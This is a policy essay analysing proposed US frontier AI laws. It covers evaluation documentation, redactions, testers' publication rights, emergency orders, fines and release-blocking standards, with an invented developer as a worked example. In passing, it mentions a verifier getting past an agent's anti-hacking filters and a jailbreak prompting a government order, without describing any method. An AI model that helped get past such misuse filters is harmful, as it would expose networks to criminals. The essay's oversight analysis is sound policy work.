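Paperwork without insight may be the hardest problem to avoid. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes a system that scores how completely developers document their tests, warns of "safetywashing", where a developer presents a high documentation score as if it showed that the test was good. STREAM has the same limit, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, because a developer could get full marks for describing a worthless test in complete detail. *Evaluation Cards* also raises the concern that a common format could displace other ways of documenting tests and entrench today's ideas of a complete evaluation, which are biased towards English and very large models.

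These are good reasons to keep the form short, review it every year, and leave room for findings that fit none of the fields, but they are weak reasons to have no form. A developer that has run a test properly already knows how many tasks the test used and which version of the model it tested, and STREAM found that a few sentences were enough for many of its criteria. A bad test is also easier to criticise when the report describes it fully. The oversight body should never grade a model by the number of completed fields.

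### Who decides what to black out

A developer that redacts its own report will sometimes hide bad news by claiming it is a trade secret. The FRONTIER Act has two sets of redaction rules, and the stricter set covers the verifiers' reports on very large developers. Under those rules, a redaction must be reasonably necessary to protect one of several listed interests, such as cybersecurity, trade secrets or privacy, and the developer has to describe and justify it. If the under secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction goes too far, the under secretary has 30 days to review it and can read the original text in private.

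Researchers and journalists could not ask for a review, although they are the most likely to notice that something useful is missing. The Act also does not specify what happens if the under secretary finds a redaction improper. The developer could face a fine for publishing a report that breaks the rules, but requiring it to restore the text within, for example, ten days would be quicker.

The rules are looser for transparency reports and yearly compliance audits. Developers still have to justify each redaction, keep the original for five years and send the under secretary a full copy. But there is no procedure for disputing a redaction, and the "reasonably necessary" test does not apply. Two clauses also conflict. One gives the under secretary a full copy of any document a developer redacts before publishing, while the other gives officials only a redacted copy of the audit report. Congress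 should apply the stricter rules to all three documents and give officials the full text of each.

A small panel whose members serve fixed terms, including a security specialist and someone from outside government and industry, could decide disputes over redactions more credibly than the oversight body. The oversight body is well placed to judge them because it can see the original text and has staff who understand it, but it may also have its own reasons for secrecy. For example, an under secretary who had licensed a careless verifier, or who worked for an administration friendly to the developer, might prefer to keep the text redacted. Developers should be able to appeal the panel's decision to a court before the text is published, because publication can't be undone.

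### Publishing without the developer's consent

Developers usually have some say over what outside testers publish. Apollo Research's warning about an early version of Claude Opus 4 became public because Anthropic chose to publish it, but another developer might have withheld it.

The FRONTIER Act would get a verifier's findings to the government without the developer's consent, but the developer would publish the report and its summary. The Act does not give verifiers or compliance auditors a right to publish anything themselves, and developers could bind them to confidentiality. The person who did the test should write the summary, because a developer could put a reassuring summary at the top of a worrying report, and many readers will read only the summary.

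Testers should be free to publish their conclusions from legally required tests without the developer's permission. They could send the developer a draft, allow 30 days for the developer to point out errors and request redactions, and then publish. If they disagreed about a redaction, the panel would decide, and the tester could release the rest in the meantime. The law should also void any contract term that forbids such publication. When testers find a weakness that criminals could use immediately, they should give the developer time to fix it before publishing, up to a fixed deadline.

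Researchers who use only the public product have no confidential information to protect, so they should not need permission to publish. They should still warn the developer about dangerous flaws before publishing.

When testing is voluntary, a developer may refuse testers who insist on a right to publish, and the public could lose the evidence altogether. Until access is compulsory, a reasonable minimum would be for testers to publish their contract terms, including who had the final say over the report, and to keep the right to say that they tested a model but could not get permission to publish the result.

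## Acting on a bad result

A published warning puts pressure on a developer but does not oblige it to change anything. The Belfer Center study found that most of the significant findings got no specific public response. Stronger consequences need someone with the authority to impose them, evidence that justifies them, and a way for the developer to object. This table lists the consequences a top-tier company would face under the FRONTIER Act, from mildest to most severe.

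| Consequence | Who decides | On what evidence | How the developer can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Congress, by requiring it after every regular assessment | The verifier's report | Redact sensitive passages, subject to review |
| Correction | The verifier recommends it; the under secretary could make some corrections compulsory | The verifier's assessment | Give reasons in a written answer |
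| Fine | A federal court, after the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general sues | Proof that the developer broke a duty | Defend the case and appeal |
| Delay or refusal of release | The Secretary of Commerce, only in an emergency | An imminent catastrophic risk | Ask for a hearing, then go to court |
| Suspension of a model in use | The Secretary of Commerce, only in an emergency | An imminent catastrophic risk | Ask for a hearing, then go to court |

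### Thirty days to answer a report

Suppose an invented top-tier company, Larkfield, sells an AI agent that can use hacking tools. Its filters should stop criminals from using the agent to break into networks, but its licensed verifier gets past them in an afternoon. The verifier recommends two corrections. Larkfield should repair the filters, and it should check who its customers are before they can connect the agent to network-scanning software. These are the latest dates the Act would allow for each step:

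| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | The verifier sends its report to the under secretary and Larkfield at the same time. |
| 14 | 15 March | Larkfield tells the verifier in writing what it has done and intends to do. It has repaired the filters but will not check customers, because it expects to lose too many of them. |
| 21 | 22 March | The verifier gives Larkfield a signed opinion that this is not enough. |
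| 30 | 31 March | Larkfield sends the under secretary the main findings, its safety framework and the verifier's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original report. |

This timetable does not clearly require Larkfield to check its customers. Larkfield must describe its plans and the verifier must judge them, but the sponsors leave the under secretary to decide by regulation when a correction is compulsory. Even then, Larkfield might not be fined for ignoring a compulsory correction, because the Act's list of finable breaches does not include breaches of those regulations.

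The under secretary might get around this by using the power to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. If every framework had to include a promise to carry out the verifier's corrections, a developer that broke the promise could face a fine for not following its own framework.

Under the current draft, Larkfield would be safer refusing openly than making a promise it does not keep. If it told the under secretary that it would check customers by June and then dropped the plan, the verifier would have to report that the statement was no longer accurate. If Larkfield had never meant to check customers, it could also be fined for misrepresentation.

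Larkfield has to publish the verifier's report, but not its answer or the verifier's opinion of that answer. A hospital thinking of buying the agent in April could read that the filters had been weak, and Larkfield could truthfully say that it had repaired them, but the hospital would not learn that the verifier still considered the risk too high. Congress should require developers to publish the verifier's opinion too. It should also require verifiers to send the opinion directly to the under secretary, who might otherwise wait nine days for Larkfield to pass it on.

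The verifier may also be wrong, for example because it tested an old version of the agent. Larkfield can point this out in its answer, but the same verifier judges the answer, and Larkfield must publish the report by day 30 either way. The under secretary could order another assessment, but Larkfield has no right to demand one. It would be fair to give developers that right, at their own expense and without extending the deadlines.

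When new information overturns an earlier conclusion, the schedule is shorter. The developer has seven days to answer the verifier's supplemental report, the verifier has seven days to judge the answer, and the government must have both by day 21. The Act does not clearly require the developer to publish the supplemental report, although it may contain the most urgent news.

### Emergency orders

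Some dangers are too urgent to leave for 30 days. If the verifier determines that Larkfield's agent poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary has no deadline for deciding what to do. The secretary could also act without a referral, and against a frontier developer of any size, though smaller developers have no verifier to make a referral.

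An emergency order could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model. It could be narrow, cutting off the network-scanning software and leaving Larkfield's other customers alone. The secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and no technical assessment. Larkfield would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger was too close. If Larkfield used all the time it had to request a hearing, the order could run like this:

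- **Day 0:** Larkfield receives the provisional order, which takes effect at once.
- **Day 10:** Larkfield asks for a hearing on the last possible day.
- **Day 40:** The secretary's time to hold the hearing and decide runs out.
- **Day 45:** The provisional order lapses, unless the secretary has replaced it with a final order.
- **Day 135:** A final order issued on day 45 lapses. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

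A final order needs a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. If the secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must also include a technical assessment that uses them. This gives officials a reason not to publish methods, because without them no assessment is required. Congress could fix this by requiring the department to publish its methods before issuing a final order.

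At the hearing, the secretary would have to share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. But the secretary would also make the decision, and could choose the officer who runs the hearing. Larkfield could separately apply to have the order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days.

Before a final order is issued, a developer could challenge a provisional one in court only on constitutional grounds. After that, the federal district court in Washington could overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. This standard is easier for the government to meet than having to convince a judge that the model is dangerous. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it, and the losing side would have 30 days to appeal.

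A secretary could therefore shut down a model for 45 days, let the order lapse, and never have to defend the evidence in court. The government's dispute with Anthropic over the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was shorter than that. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that the government let some American companies use Mythos again two weeks after Commerce's order. Under the Act, the secretary might not have had to rule on Anthropic's request for a hearing within those two weeks.

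The Act would still improve on what happened in June. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the government had enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog said that the export control rules Commerce probably relied on were a strained fit. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objected that the public had never seen the criteria. The Act would at least require the secretary to send every emergency order to Congress within three days and to publish the final ones.

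It would also make these orders the government's only lawful way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if officials used export controls for that purpose instead. Officials might try to avoid the rule by citing another reason, such as espionage, and a court would then have to decide whether that was the real reason.

### What a breach would cost

S. 2938 sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day and no maximum. The FRONTIER Act generally sets a maximum of $1 million per violation per day and no minimum. The last column of this table compares the fine for a 20-day breach with $5 billion, the revenue a company must exceed over 36 months to reach the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

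| Breach lasting 20 days | Fine | Share of $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938: refusing to take part in federal testing | At least $20 million | At least 0.4% |
| FRONTIER Act: one breach of a reporting or verification duty | At most $20 million | At most 0.4% |
| FRONTIER Act: operating without registering | $200,000 | 0.004% |
| FRONTIER Act: disobeying an emergency order | At most $200 million | At most 4% |

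A company at the threshold takes in about $4.6 million a day on average, so $20 million is a little over four days' revenue. If a new model brought in an extra $3 million in profit a day, the company could pay the $1 million and still come out $2 million ahead. Several breaches at once would multiply the fine. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order the company to comply, which is probably a greater threat to a rich developer than the fine.

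A $200 million fine for disobeying an emergency order is harder to treat as a business expense, because it is about 44 days' revenue for the same company. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

The minimum fine in S. 2938 would be hardest on small companies. A start-up that trained a covered model and refused to take part for 20 days would face the same minimum as Google. The senators do not specify who would set the fine above the minimum, or how a developer could appeal. Fines that rise with a company's revenue would work better than either bill's flat amounts. A committee aide told Roll Call that penalties under Senator Cantwell's framework could be civil or criminal, depending on the violation.

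The FRONTIER Act's list of breaches that carry fines also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It includes a clause about state attorneys general, which places no duties on developers, and leaves out the next clause, which requires developers and verifiers to keep assessment records for five years. It also omits the duty to show officials the unredacted report and its supporting materials. The Attorney General could still ask a court to enforce both duties, but Congress should add them to the list.

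### Weighing benefits against risks

Before anyone can block a model for failing, they need a standard for what counts as failure. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model fails unless its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Suppose Larkfield's next model is expected to bring $3 billion in benefits and has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the model meets the standard. If the chance is one in 200, the expected harm is $5 billion and the model fails. No current test can reliably tell those two probabilities apart, so a verifier could honestly reach either conclusion.

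The standard could also let a developer skip cheap precautions. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would halve the one-in-1,000 chance. The safeguard would prevent $500 million in expected harm, but the standard wouldn't require it because the model already passes.

Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care instead. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that a draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Rozen's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the Secretary of Commerce could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. A duty of care would probably require the $10 million safeguard, because courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would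 prevent. However, Reuters could not determine which precautions the negotiators would consider reasonable, and Stan noted that they had not published the text.

Congress could use both standards. A developer would first have to take every reasonable precaution, and the verifier would then judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

### Should a failed test block release?

S. 2938 has no pass mark. Under the FRONTIER Act, whether the secretary can block a model after a bad result depends on the word "imminent". The act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is itself only a risk of disaster, so on a literal reading the secretary could block any model that carries such a risk today, even if any disaster was years away. On a narrower reading, the disaster itself must be close; otherwise, a developer could release a model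 that its verifier had found unacceptable.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, seems to favour the narrower reading, since it concludes that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. A separate bipartisan bill would set a lower threshold for action. It would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems it considers capable of causing catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

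The Senate draft would go further than the FRONTIER Act by letting the government block the release of models it considers unsafe. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft may never become law. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, and with the talks stalled, Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

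The best argument against blocking is that tests produce false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 200 new models are dangerous, and that a test catches eight of them but also fails 10% of the safe ones. Of the 27 models it fails, 19 are safe. The June order shows the harm a mistake can do. According to the Cato Institute (2026), customers everywhere lost two models over a narrow jailbreak that researchers at Amazon had found.

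A second team could retest the 27 models that failed. If it had the same error rates as the first team and made its mistakes independently, it would fail about six of the dangerous models and two of the safe ones. That would clear nearly all the false alarms, but also about two dangerous models that the first team had caught. A good second result should therefore not cancel a bad first one unless the testers can explain what went wrong the first time.

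Developers also object to the delay. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, Trump dropped a planned 90-day review period for cybersecurity testing after industry leaders argued that it would slow American companies relative to China. The voluntary scheme that replaced it allows up to 30 days. A partial release can make the wait less disruptive. The administration reportedly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group first, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Larkfield could do the same with customers it had checked while testers finished their work.

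The government can lift a mistaken delay, but some releases are permanent. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, an emergency order can stop the developer from distributing them but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. To prevent those copies from spreading, the government has to act before release.

Leaving a blocking power out of the law would not stop the government from blocking models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that officials tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release before the June order. The Center for American Progress describes the result as de facto licensing that is voluntary in name only. Developers already face this power, without the deadlines, published reasons or appeals that a law could give them.

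On balance, a clear failure should briefly block release. If a model exceeds a limit that the developer and the tester agreed on in advance, the developer should have to wait, for example, 30 days while another team repeats the test and the developer improves its safeguards. If the uncertainty range includes the limit, the result should lead to more testing, not an automatic block. Models with downloadable weights should face a stricter limit, because nobody can correct a mistaken release later.

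The Senate negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. Officials should be able to block a model for 30 days on their own authority, but should need a judge's approval to extend the block. If the developer has to sue to lift a block, a weak government case could still keep a safe model off the market for months. If the government has to sue before it can block anything, the developer could release the model before a judge rules. A 30-day block would give the government time to prepare its case, and it would have to show its evidence within a month to get an extension.
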